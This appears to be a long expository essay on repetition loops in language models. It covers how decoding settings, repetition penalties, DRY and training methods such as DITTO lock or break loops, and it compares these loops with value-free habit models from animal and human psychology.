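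Chen and Wang call a position locked when the decoding rule leaves only the copied token. They proved that top-p sampling with p above 0.5 locks a position exactly when the copy probability is at least p. Min-p locks a position when the second most probable token falls below the required fraction of the top token's probability. Greedy decoding locks it when the copied token is the most probable one, so a winner rate of 1 means the whole sentence is locked. Top-k with k of at least 2 can't lock a position by itself because it always keeps a second token, but applying it before top-p makes locking easier.

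A loop is permanent only if every position stays locked, so the model can escape through a single uncertain token. Suppose the first 19 tokens of a 20-token loop each have a copy probability of 0.99, and the last has 0.94 with a runner-up at 0.03. Under plain sampling, the model starts between four and five more copies on average. Top-p sampling at 0.95 locks the first 19 tokens but keeps two candidates for the last one, with probabilities rescaled to about 0.97 and 0.03. The loop can then end only at the last token, and the average rises to about 32 copies.

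Chen and Wang tested how often whole sentences lock by repeating Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese, along with some handwritten dialogue, lists and code. The typical token was above the threshold from the first repetition, but the least certain tokens took longer. Under top-p at 0.9, half of the sentences locked completely within 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. In a sample of 150 texts per model, 71% to 100% stayed locked through the last ten repetitions measured, while none did under plain sampling.

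These tests supplied the repetitions, so they show what would happen to a loop that got that far. When the models wrote freely, truncation mattered less than the lock results suggest. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables and JSON, a text format for data, and counted how many of 360 outputs looped until they reached the limit of 3,000 tokens:

| Decoding | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
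|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6 with truncation | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 without truncation always leaves some chance of escaping a loop, so no loop can be permanent. Even so, most of the loops that looked endless remained at this setting, and raising the temperature to 1 prevented far more of them. For outputs of this length, a tiny chance of escape is therefore little better than no chance.

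### Temperature

Some remedies reduce the number of copies of the repeated text that the model can read. LoopGuard deletes them from the cache, and a developer can clear an agent's context. Neuron edits and further training change the model's probabilities. The most common remedies change only how the program uses the model's probabilities to choose the next token.

Temperature does this by changing the ratio between the probabilities of the copied token and its rivals. In the 20-token sentence with a copy probability of 0.999, if a single rival has the remaining 0.001 at each position, the ratio is 999 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the ratio to its square root, about 32 to 1, and the model starts only about two more copies on average, down from 50. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio, to about a million to 1, and the average rises to about 50,000.

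When a program uses both temperature and truncation, their order matters. The Transformers library from Hugging Face applies temperature first by default. At a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, a copy probability of 0.823 is then enough to lock a position, instead of 0.9. The program llama.cpp, used for running models on personal computers, truncates first by default. In that order, a token left alone in the set after truncation stays alone at any temperature, so raising the temperature can't unlock the position.

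A higher temperature also makes every other choice in the text more random. For Llama-3.1-8B, a temperature of 1 without truncation removed all the loops that had reached the limit, but the model produced only 47% of the requested list items, down from 66%. Raising the temperature is at best a stopgap, because it doesn't correct the learning errors that Pipis and colleagues found behind loops in reasoning models.

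### Penalties on repeated tokens

A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the raw score of every token that has already occurred. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each occurrence. If the rivals are all new to the text, subtracting d from the copied token's score lowers its log-odds by exactly d. (Rivals that have also occurred before lose points too, which partly cancels the effect.)

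A presence penalty of 1 lowers a copied token's log-odds from 6.9 to 5.9, which reduces its probability from 0.999 to 0.997. Under plain sampling, this cuts the 20-token loop from about 50 copies to about 19. Under top-p at 0.95, it has no effect because 0.997 is still above the threshold. In general, a penalty that can't exceed D only raises the probability the copied token needs before the penalty for the loop to lock. With top-p at 0.9, a D of 1, 2 or 3 raises that probability to 0.961, 0.985 or 0.9945. The loop still locks if self-reinforcement carries the token past the new threshold.

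A penalty that keeps growing can always break the lock, as long as the unused tokens keep some minimum share of the probability. With a frequency penalty of 0.5 per occurrence, the probability of a token that occurs once per copy drops below the 0.95 threshold after eight copies if its probability before the penalty stays at 0.999. But programs often count only recent text. The default window in llama.cpp is 64 tokens, so a token that occurs once in a 20-token loop is counted at most four times. Its penalty stops at 2, which is too small to break the lock.

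Chen and Wang combined several penalties with top-p at 0.9 and measured how many of the 150 repeated texts stayed locked through the last ten repetitions. The table gives the range across the eleven models:

| Penalty added | How it behaves in a loop | Texts still locked |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71–100% |
| Presence, 1.0 | constant | 19–100% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | stops growing | 15–99% |
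| Frequency, whole context | keeps growing | 0% |

The lowest values in the two bounded rows come from Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, more than half of the texts stayed locked in both rows.

The growing penalty also falls on words that a long text needs. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote structured output with a frequency penalty of 0.1 counted over 4,096 tokens, the number of loops that reached the limit fell from 54 to 7. But the model produced only 43% of the requested items, down from 66% without the penalty, and the number of outputs that contained a loop at some point rose from 58 to 85.

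The repetition penalty is a third kind. It divides a repeated token's raw score by a number θ if the score is positive and multiplies it by θ if it is negative. Both operations lower the score, but by an amount that depends on where zero is. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, shows that this is a problem because training does not fix the position of zero. Adding the same constant to all of a model's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged. Suppose the copied token has a score of 20 and an unused token has 16. With θ at 1.3, the copied token drops to 15.4, and the unused token becomes more likely. If 15 is first subtracted from both scores, they become 5 and 1, with the same probabilities as before. But the penalty now lowers the copied token only to 3.8, so it remains more likely and the loop continues.

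Hollows tested this on five models by adding 5 to all the scores in one run and subtracting 5 in another. With θ at 1.3, 58% to 96% of the greedily decoded tokens differed between the two runs, while none differed with a presence penalty. The percentages overstate how often the shift directly changes a choice, because two texts that diverge at one word stay different afterwards. Still, in four of the models, the typical text diverged within its first ten tokens. A θ of 1.3 can therefore be a strong penalty in one model and a weak one in another.

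The penalty also applies to repetition that a format requires, such as the brackets, commas and quotation marks in JSON. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON to match 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. That fell to 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. Most of the valid outputs at 1.3 were for specifications that required almost no content.

Lazaridis and colleagues found similar damage in program code. They asked Gemma 4 E4B for a long Rust program 30 times. At a penalty of 1.30, 22 of the 30 outputs ran to the maximum length, and at least 20 of those degraded into invalid code. One output used "writable!", a command that does not exist in Rust, after the penalty had lowered the score of the real command, "writeln!". In refusals, "I cannot help with that" sometimes became "I cannot help with thus". They tested only one coding prompt. No output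 was corrupted at 1.15, and the 31-billion-parameter model wrote sound code even at 1.30.

A milder penalty may only change how the model fails. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the 31-billion-parameter model up to 8,000 tokens on three prompts that tended to cause loops. A penalty of 1.15 reduced the number of outputs with exact loops from 24 of 48 to 4. But the number in which the model was still correcting itself at the limit rose from 6 to 17, and the number that ended naturally rose only from 16 to 18. The 26-billion-parameter model benefited more, and its natural endings rose from 14 to 29.

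Hollows proposes applying θ to the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the raw scores. This raises a repeated token's probability to the power θ, so the penalty no longer depends on where zero falls among the raw scores. At the same θ of 1.3, the share of valid JSON returned to 97%, but much of that recovery comes from a weaker penalty. The new version does almost nothing against a tight loop, because a repeated token with a probability of 0.999 only drops to 0.9987 when raised to the power 1.3. In four of seven models, no θ up to 10 suppressed repetition as much as the old version did at settings of 1.15 and above.

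### Blocking and DRY

N-gram blocking, the hard block that reduced Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy so much, assigns zero probability to any token that would complete an n-token sequence already in the text. This prevents a loop from completing another copy of a sentence at least n tokens long, but it also prevents the model from reusing a phrase of that length when the text needs it.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes the same event gradually. Before each token, the program looks for earlier places in the context that match the end of the current text. If the longest match that was followed by token v is m tokens long, DRY lowers the score of v by

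λ · b^(m − a), provided m ≥ a.

The usual settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. The penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 23 for eight. A copy probability of 0.999 corresponds to log-odds of only 6.9, so the growing penalty on an uninterrupted match soon makes another copy very unlikely.

Weidmann and colleagues, whose first author created DRY, tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended a match of at least four tokens:

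| Method | Tokens that extend a match |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Placebo | 12.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% |

The placebo penalized randomly chosen tokens as often as DRY intervened, so the 47% reduction under DRY comes from targeting the right tokens rather than from disturbing the text. Human raters also compared 600 pairs of outputs. For avoiding loops, they preferred DRY to no intervention in 48% of comparisons and preferred no intervention in 7%. For keeping the formatting intact, they preferred DRY to a repetition penalty by 64% to 8%.

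The main tests provide little evidence about permanent loops because they used a temperature of 1 without truncation, where no loop can become permanent, and stopped after 256 tokens. In a further test on two of the models, with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9, DRY still reduced the rate from 13.6% to 7.9%.

To protect formatting, DRY doesn't let a match extend across certain characters, called sequence breakers. The defaults are the line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk, and DRY never penalizes these characters themselves. In one test, DRY penalized tokens required by the format at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them.

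Chen and Wang found that the breakers leave a gap. Each breaker resets the length of the match. If the longest stretch without a breaker in a repeated text has g tokens, no match can be longer than g − 1, and the penalty can never exceed

λ · b^(g − 1 − a).

For g = 6, the limit is 4.3. With top-p at 0.9, any token with a copy probability above about 0.9985 then stays locked no matter how many times the text repeats. Many JSON records, short lines and quoted dialogue have such short stretches, and these models also loop most in structured output.

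To test the explanation, Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every g tokens in ordinary sentences. Among the sentences that locked under top-p alone, all stayed locked under DRY at g = 2, 61% at g = 6, and 1 of 415 at g = 8. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, none of 2,843 stayed locked. Text that six models wrote freely showed the same pattern. DRY reduced the number of loops from 448 to 199, and none of the remaining loops had more than seven tokens in a row without a breaker.

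Their remedy adds a penalty based on how many times the same 24 tokens, including breakers, were followed by the same next token earlier in the text. The penalty is 0.8 at the second such place and triples with each further one. Of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 167 contained a loop with DRY alone, and 150 of those looped until the length limit. With the added penalty, 34 contained a loop and none reached the limit. The remaining loops in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B ended after a median of six and five repetitions, respectively.

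Whether DRY harms reasoning is less settled. Weidmann and colleagues found almost no change on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 92.1% without DRY and 92.0% with it. Chen and Wang found losses in smaller models, especially on the harder problems of MATH-500:

| Model and test | Without DRY | With DRY | Count penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
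| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 49.2% |

A derivation has to repeat its own expressions, and DRY starts to penalize a repeat after a few tokens. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a+5)(b+2) and then gave (a+5)(a+2) as its answer. DRY searched the last 4,096 tokens for repeats in these tests, but only the last 1,024 in those of Weidmann and colleagues. With the shorter range, Qwen3-4B scored 5 points higher on MATH-500, still 9 points below its score without DRY. Model size may explain much of the remaining difference, but neither study tested the large model on the harder problems.

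Using the count penalty instead of DRY kept accuracy close to normal, and only one of the 1,800 structured outputs looped to the limit. The count penalty still interferes when a user wants repetition. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B to copy text exactly in 16 tasks, and ran each task ten times per setting. Out of 160 attempts per setting, 126 succeeded without a penalty, 76 with the count penalty and 29 with DRY.

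### Training the model to stop

The remedies above don't change the model's tendency to repeat, so they have to counteract it at every step. Unlikelihood training tries to reduce that tendency by training the model, alongside ordinary training, to assign lower probability to tokens that have already appeared in the context. A stronger version also works on whole sequences. Neither version distinguishes useful repetition from useless repetition.

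DITTO, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains the model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence until they fill the context. If pₙ(l) is the probability of the sentence's l-th token in copy n, the loss for that token is

−log(1 − |pₙ(l) − λ · pₙ₋₁(l)|).

Training holds the previous copy's probability, pₙ₋₁(l), fixed and adjusts only pₙ(l). The loss is zero when pₙ(l) equals λ times pₙ₋₁(l). (This λ is unrelated to the one in DRY.) With λ = 1, the target probability stays the same from copy to copy, so there is no self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues used 0.5 for open-ended text, which makes each token's target probability half what it was in the previous copy. For a 20-token sentence, this divides the probability of a full copy by about a million. A model that met this target would leave a loop almost at once under plain sampling, and its copy probabilities would soon be too low for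 top-p sampling to lock into the loop.

They took their model with 750 million parameters and trained it for another 10,000 steps, half on artificial repetitions and half on ordinary text. The ordinary half matters because the model still has to learn when to reuse a name or a phrase. Under greedy decoding, they compared the results with those of unlikelihood training:

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | Similarity to human text (MAUVE, 0 to 1) |
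|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

The stronger version of unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but the model's text was often barely related to the prompt. Unlikelihood training also did not remove self-reinforcement, so a loop that started could still persist.

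DITTO made copy probabilities fall with repetition and slightly improved the model's predictions of real text. Human raters preferred its output to the ordinary model's in 84% of comparisons under greedy decoding and 65% under top-p. But its greedy output still contained about twenty times as many repeated four-word sequences as human text. The artificial examples repeat whole sentences, so they train the model less directly against shorter repeats. The best λ also depended on the task. A much gentler setting of 0.9 worked better than 0.5 for news summaries, which a different model wrote.

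## Habits without value in animals and people

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether repetition alone can strengthen actions in animals and people, as it strengthens phrases in a language model's context. Edward Thorndike proposed two laws of learning more than a century ago. The law of effect says that rewarded actions become more likely, and the law of exercise says that people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarded. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) note in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* that the law of effect became a foundation of modern learning theory, while the law of exercise is much less well known.

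### Testing what a rat has learned

Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever that delivers food. It may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it, which psychologists call goal-directed action. Or it may press out of habit, with the sight of the lever triggering the press directly, without the rat considering the food. The two look the same as long as the rat is hungry and the lever works. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that they differ if the food loses its value or pressing stops producing it, because a goal-directed rat then adjusts its pressing.

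Outcome devaluation tests the first of these changes. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes the typical version, in which the experimenter lets the trained rat eat as much of the food as it likes, then returns it to the lever and counts the presses. A goal-directed rat presses less because it no longer wants the food, but a habitual rat keeps pressing. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a more selective version with two actions. The animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then has its fill of one. If it now avoids only the action that produced that reward, general tiredness or a full stomach can't explain it.

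The lever delivers no food during the test. If it did, the rat could learn to press less by tasting the unwanted food, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the rat had already connected pressing with that food. Rats gradually press less when they get no food, so researchers compare the rat with others whose food has kept its value.

Contingency degradation leaves the food desirable but stops it from depending on the action. Suppose pressing brings food half the time and waiting brings none. The experimenter then adds free food until waiting also brings it half the time. Pressing no longer gets the rat any extra food, so a goal-directed rat presses less, while a habitual one keeps pressing.

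Animals usually become less sensitive to both tests after long training, which researchers have taken to mean that a goal-directed action has turned into a habit. But Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) note in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* that some recent animal studies conflict with this.

### What a habit might store

Many computational neuroscientists have explained habits with cached values. A cached value is a stored estimate of how much reward an action has brought, used without working out its present consequences. After each action, the learner moves the estimate Q a little towards the reward R it has just received:

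Q ← Q + α(R − Q),

where α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. Q is only a number, with no record of what the reward was. When the rat has eaten its fill, nothing connects its lack of appetite with the value of pressing the lever, so Q stays high and the rat keeps pressing. This way of learning is known as model-free reinforcement learning, because the learner has no model of what its actions lead to.

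A value-free habit follows the law of exercise instead. It strengthens each time the animal performs the action and contains no information about the outcome. Reward can still influence which habits form, but only because animals tend to perform rewarded actions more often.

Practice may also join several actions into one unit, or chunk. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, give the example of a regular tea drinker who puts a teabag in the pot, adds hot water and pours the tea. The drinker chooses the whole sequence for its outcome, but each step then triggers the next, so they could add the water automatically.

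### A model of value-free habit

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned the law of exercise into a computational model with a habit controller, a goal-directed controller and an arbiter that sets how much each contributes. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, presents a simplified form of the model's equations with one type of reward.

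The habit controller keeps a strength Hₐ for every action a in a given situation. After each choice, it updates them all by

Hₐ ← Hₐ + αₕ(xₐ − Hₐ),

where xₐ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others, and αₕ is the habit learning rate. The difference xₐ − Hₐ is an action prediction error. It is large when the animal does something unusual for that situation and small when it does the usual thing. Reward doesn't appear anywhere in the equation.

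If Hₐ starts at 0 and the animal takes the same action n times in a row, its strength is

Hₐ = 1 − (1 − αₕ)ⁿ.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the strength is 0.10 after one repeat, 0.65 after 10 and 0.88 after 20. It would be the same whether each press brought food, a shock or nothing. Each repeat adds less than the one before, and the strength can never exceed 1.

Habits in this model also fade when the animal does something else. If it switches to a new action after 20 repeats of the old one, the new habit becomes slightly stronger than the old after six choices. At a learning rate of 0.01, replacing a fully formed habit would take about 69 choices. How long a habit takes to replace therefore depends heavily on the learning rate.

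The goal-directed controller estimates how much reward each action will bring. Collingwood's simplified version updates this estimate in the same way as a cached value, but the controller in the original model distinguishes between types of reward, so it can adapt when the animal's needs change. For example, it can represent that a lever brings food and that the animal is no longer hungry.

The arbiter calculates the weight w of the habit controller:

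w = 1 / (1 + exp(w_g·g − wₕ·h − w₀)).

Here g measures how much the expected rewards of the available actions differ, and h measures how much their habit strengths differ. The constants w_g and wₕ set how strongly g and h count, and w₀ is a fixed bias towards habit. The goal-directed controller gets more weight when the choice of action makes a large difference to reward, and the habit controller gets more when one habit is much stronger than the others. With w_g and wₕ both at 5 and w₀ at 0, habit has a weight of 0.12 when g is 0.5 and h is 0.1, and 0.88 when those two values are swapped.

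The arbiter then combines the two controllers into an overall drive towards each action,

Dₐ = w·βₕ·Hₐ + (1 − w)·β_g·Qₐ,

where βₕ and β_g are scaling constants. The probability of choosing an action is exp(Dₐ) divided by the sum of exp(D) over all actions. This is the same formula that a language model uses to turn raw scores into probabilities.

The habit controller learns from every action, including those the goal-directed controller chose. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe this as the goal-directed system passing behaviour on to the habit system. A rat may first press a lever because it wants food, and the habit controller learns the press but not the reason for it.

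### What the simulations reproduce

Miller and colleagues showed that the model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation. Both changes remove the advantage of pressing, but neither directly changes the strength of the pressing habit. They also lower g, which shifts weight towards habit, because the actions now differ less in expected reward. The simulated animal therefore keeps pressing after long training, but has little reason to press after short training, when the habit is still weak.

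The model also explains why habits form faster under some reward schedules. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so pressing twice as fast brings about twice as much food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a delay and the next press collects it, so extra presses bring little more. This weak link between pressing rate and reward keeps g low and gives habit more weight. To simulate this, Miller and colleagues extended the model from single choices to rates of pressing.

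The simulations also produced perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat earlier choices regardless of feedback. A cached value doesn't predict this repetition if the earlier choice brought no reward. Some later models of human choice include a similar habit term. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* uses such a term so that a choice can influence many later choices instead of only the next.

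In another simulation, from the chapter by Miller and colleagues, action A initially brought a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials the reward rates swapped. The goal-directed controller soon favoured B, but the habit controller kept favouring A long after the swap, until the simulated animal had begun to choose B more consistently. The habit controller's weight gradually fell during this period because B now had a higher expected reward than A, and this drop allowed the animal to switch to B.

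The simulations show that value-free repetition can explain the classic findings, but animals may learn differently. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, object that Miller's model relies on a separate arbiter, for which there is little evidence in the brain, and that it doesn't predict how decision times change as a habit forms. In their alternative, preferences for the available actions build up over time until one reaches a threshold. A habit gives its action a head start, and goals determine how fast each preference grows. This model also assumes that habits grow through repetition alone, and it reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and slow reversal without an arbiter. So the case for value-free learning doesn't depend on Miller's way of combining habits with goals.

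### Where cached value and repetition come apart

The standard devaluation test can't distinguish a cached value from a value-free habit. Suppose a rat receives a reward of 1 for each of 20 presses, with both learning rates at 0.1. The experimenter then makes the food worthless away from the lever. For illustration, suppose the rat goes on pressing and receives the worthless food each time:

| Stage | Cached value of pressing | Value-free habit strength |
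|---|---|---|
| After 10 rewarded presses | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| After 20 rewarded presses | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| After the food is devalued, before another press | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| After 10 presses for worthless food | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| After 20 presses for worthless food | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Devaluing the food doesn't immediately change the cached value or the habit strength, because the rat hasn't yet pressed the lever and received the worthless food. Once it has, the cached value falls while the habit continues to grow. In a real animal, the goal-directed controller might stop the pressing, and the habit would then weaken as the animal did other things.

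Contingency degradation distinguishes the accounts more directly, because the animal keeps acting and receiving food throughout the change. Collingwood repeats an argument by Dezfouli and Balleine that a cached-value learner should learn that waiting is now as good as pressing, or better if pressing delays the food, and so press less. It is hard to explain on the cached-value account why overtrained animals continue to press.

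The two accounts also differ on what it takes to change a habit, as Shenhav explains in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). If a habit depends on value, relearning the value of its outcome should be enough. In Miller's model, a person also has to do something else often enough for a new habit to overtake the old one.

Some evidence supports value-free learning in the brain. Collingwood compared models of the dopamine activity that Greenstreet and colleagues recorded in mice. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, action prediction errors matched the recordings better than reward prediction errors did. Neuroscientists have long associated dopamine with reward prediction errors, which are the R − Q in the cached-value update. The better match supports the existence of the signal that Miller's model requires, but it doesn't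 establish that the signal causes habits.

### Evidence from people

Researchers have had trouble producing habits in people in the laboratory. According to Nebe and colleagues, only one study had shown that long training on a classic task made people insensitive to devaluation, and two larger studies failed to replicate that result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits. The training may have been too short, or the change in value so obvious that participants thought about what they were doing.

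*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López et al., 2026) argues that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits when the devaluation doesn't fully work. For example, someone who keeps choosing a snack after eating some of it may still want it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews related experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts people or animals to act. Weak devaluation, such as letting them eat their fill of one food, didn't affect these cue-driven actions, but strong and complete devaluation greatly disrupted them.

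Nebe and colleagues avoided this problem by manipulating repetition itself. They published their hypotheses and methods as part of a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. In most earlier tasks, people chose the more rewarding option more often, so the effects of reward and repetition were mixed together. The researchers designed two tasks to separate them:

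- In the Reward Pairs task, they varied how much the options paid and how often participants chose them independently of each other. They then tested choices without giving rewards.
- In the Unrewarded Habit task, they instructed participants to choose some options more often than others, without any external reward.

Participants trained under time pressure for several days in stable conditions. The more often they had chosen an option during training, the stronger their habit of choosing it was in the test. The unrewarded task matters most here because a cached record of external rewards can't explain why one option in that task became more habitual than another.

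The same study gives less support to the idea that repetition explains habits in general. Nebe and colleagues also gave participants two devaluation tasks, a contingency degradation task and a common test of model-free learning. If these all measured a single tendency to form habits, people who showed strong habits in one task should have shown them in the others. The researchers found no such relationship, and no link with the habits participants reported in everyday life. Repetition can strengthen a choice in the laboratory, but this effect may have little to do with everyday habits.

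Legler and colleagues looked for a repetition bias in sequences of actions. Seventy people moved a character around a five-by-five grid of coloured circles, each worth a positive or negative number of points. They had six seconds to make four moves and tried to match a target score, which changed from trial to trial. The reward was 100 minus twice the distance from the target, with a minimum of zero. A marked default sequence gave a constant number of points on average, so its reward depended on the current target. At the largest expected gap from the target, 24 points, the default sequence still earned a reward of about 52.

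The default sequence was among the best available in 43.75% of the 320 trials. In the rest, at least one other sequence had a higher expected reward. The design therefore let participants practise the default sequence many times and then face trials where repeating it was a mistake.

The researchers' model counted how often a participant had used each sequence and turned these counts into a prior probability. It then multiplied the prior by how well the sequence suited the current target. Suppose planning alone favours sequence B over A by 0.6 to 0.4, but past use favours A by 0.7 to 0.3. The products are 0.28 for A and 0.18 for B, so past use reverses the preference and the model chooses A about 61% of the time.

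Models that combined reward with repetition explained participants' choices best, and the strength of the repetition bias varied considerably between people. However, participants could have favoured the default sequence for reasons other than repetition. It was marked on the screen, spared them the effort of planning, and occasionally earned them a bonus in half the blocks. The researchers did model a bias towards every sequence, not only the default. They also excluded four people who used one sequence in more than 90% of trials, which may have removed some of the strongest repeaters. They state that they were not testing habit formation, so the result is better evidence of a bias in choice than of a habit that persists against a person's goals.

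Time pressure can make conflicts between habits and goals easier to see. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that goal-directed control can't overrule habitual responses made within about 600 milliseconds. Collingwood analysed data from a timed experiment by Hardwick and colleagues and found that a model with value-free habits best described most participants' behaviour.

### The case for value

Some theorists think habits depend on reward. In *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019), the habit system learns from reward prediction errors, while a goal-directed system tracks how closely the rate of an action correlates with the rate of its outcome. This correlation is weaker on interval schedules, where pressing faster brings little extra food. The theory can therefore explain why these schedules favour habits without assuming that habits are value-free, so the effect of schedules doesn't settle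 whether habits depend on reward.

Reward also seems to influence habits in people. Melnikoff and colleagues describe an experiment by Hackel and colleagues in which participants interacted with partners who gave them different rewards. The more a partner had rewarded them, the more often they chose that partner again, even when they had current information about the partner's value. Past reward affected these choices directly, as a cached value would. In a study by McCloskey and Johnson, people reported performing everyday behaviours more automatically when they found them more rewarding. This is weaker evidence against value-free habit, because people also repeat rewarding behaviours more often.

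Morris and Cushman, whose work Melnikoff and colleagues also discuss, found evidence of both cached values and chunked sequences. They concluded that what people call habits probably involves several mechanisms. On this view, value-free repetition could be one of them.

A harder objection is that repeating a choice may itself change how much a person values it. Nebe and colleagues cite studies in which choosing something made people like it more, even when they hadn't seen what the choice led to. Practice also makes an action quicker and easier, and Hommel argues that people prefer practised actions for that reason. Either effect could make a frequently chosen option more attractive without any external reward. The Unrewarded Habit task rules out differences in payment as the cause, but participants could still have come to value the familiar option more.

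## Whether a repetition loop is a value-free habit

Repetition is hard to separate from value in experiments on people. It is easier to separate in language model loops, because a model trained only to predict text isn't rewarded for any particular phrase.

The table compares a loop with a habit as Miller and colleagues model it.

| | Value-free habit | Repetition loop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The situation in which the animal acted before | The words that preceded the same token in earlier copies |
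| Growth | Fast at first, then slower, at the same rate for every action | Fast at first, then slower, and faster for text that was probable to begin with |
| Ceiling | Fixed | Level, or still rising slowly after 200 copies |
| Where the strength lies | In the learner | In the context |
| What weakens it | Doing something else, usually many times | Deleting the copies, or writing something that breaks the match with them |
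| Role of reward | None in the update, though animals repeat rewarded actions more often | None in a model trained only to predict text |

The similar growth curves are weak evidence of a shared process, since many processes that approach a limit have this shape. The ceilings also differ. In Miller's model with two actions, a scaling constant of 5 and all the weight on habit, the log-odds of the repeated action can't exceed 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993. In most of the newer language models that Chen and Wang measured, the log-odds of the copied token were still rising slowly after 200 copies.

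Habits and repetition loops both take over when nothing else stands out. Miller's model gives habit more weight when the available actions differ little in expected reward. Duan and colleagues found that loops in reasoning models generally follow an impasse in the reasoning. If the model spreads its probability thinly over many possible next steps, the copied step can easily become the most likely. The parts of the network that favour copying add to the copied token's score, so this doesn't require an arbiter like the one in Miller's model.

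The biggest difference is that a loop gains strength only within its context. A rat with a lever habit will press again when it returns to the box the next day. A model that has just written the South Crater sentence forty times starts its next conversation with the same parameters as before, so it may loop again on the same prompt, but no more readily than it did the first time. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call a changed state "in-context" if it disappears in a fresh conversation and "lasting" if it survives one. A loop is an in-context state, so it can resemble a habit only within a single context.

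The context also keeps much more information than a habit does. Miller's habit controller does not use the outcome of an action even when there is one. A context holds the whole text, including any consequences it mentions, and the model can use them in later predictions. The South Crater loop had no outcomes to store, so it was value-free in a weaker sense than a rat's habit that persists after the food has become worthless.

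Loops are easier to interrupt than habits. With a learning rate of 0.1, one different action removes only a tenth of a habit's strength. *FOCUS & RePAIR* reports that a minimal change where a loop begins can often disrupt it. But the repeated text stays in the context, and the model may start copying it again if the same cue returns.

### The case for the comparison

The results with random strings are the best reason to take the comparison seriously. Xu and colleagues trained their model only to predict Wikipedia text, and the probability of a meaningless string still rose as they repeated it. A cached value can't explain this, because the training involved no reward. The string also hadn't occurred in the training text, so the model had no earlier experience of it.

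Training works by feedback, since it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, but that feedback strengthens copying in general rather than the copying of this string. The parameters no longer change during the test. Similarly, evolution could have given animals a habit system because it was useful, without reward playing any part in how a particular habit grows.

The effect also reinforces itself when a model writes freely. In the speech experiment, making PersonaPlex say "purple" a few times led it to say the word more often on its own, and each new "purple" also entered the context. The law of exercise describes this pattern, in which an action raises its own probability without reward.

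### Habit or inference

If a sentence has already appeared several times in a text, a good predictor would assign high probability to another copy. The loop might therefore start as a reasonable prediction that a repetitive document will keep repeating, which the decoding rule turns into output.

A repetition loop that comes from prediction could still be a habit, because habits can be a form of prediction. Miller's habit controller learns from action prediction errors, and Legler and colleagues modelled repetition bias in people as a prior probability. A language model likewise predicts what comes next, and its own output then makes the prediction come true.

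The two explanations differ on whether evidence other than the repeats can change the tendency to repeat. Suppose a text repeats a sentence ten times and then states that the repeats were a printing error and the article resumes below. A good predictor would expect few further copies. Habit strength in Miller's account would stay the same, because only actions change it and reading an explanation isn't an action.

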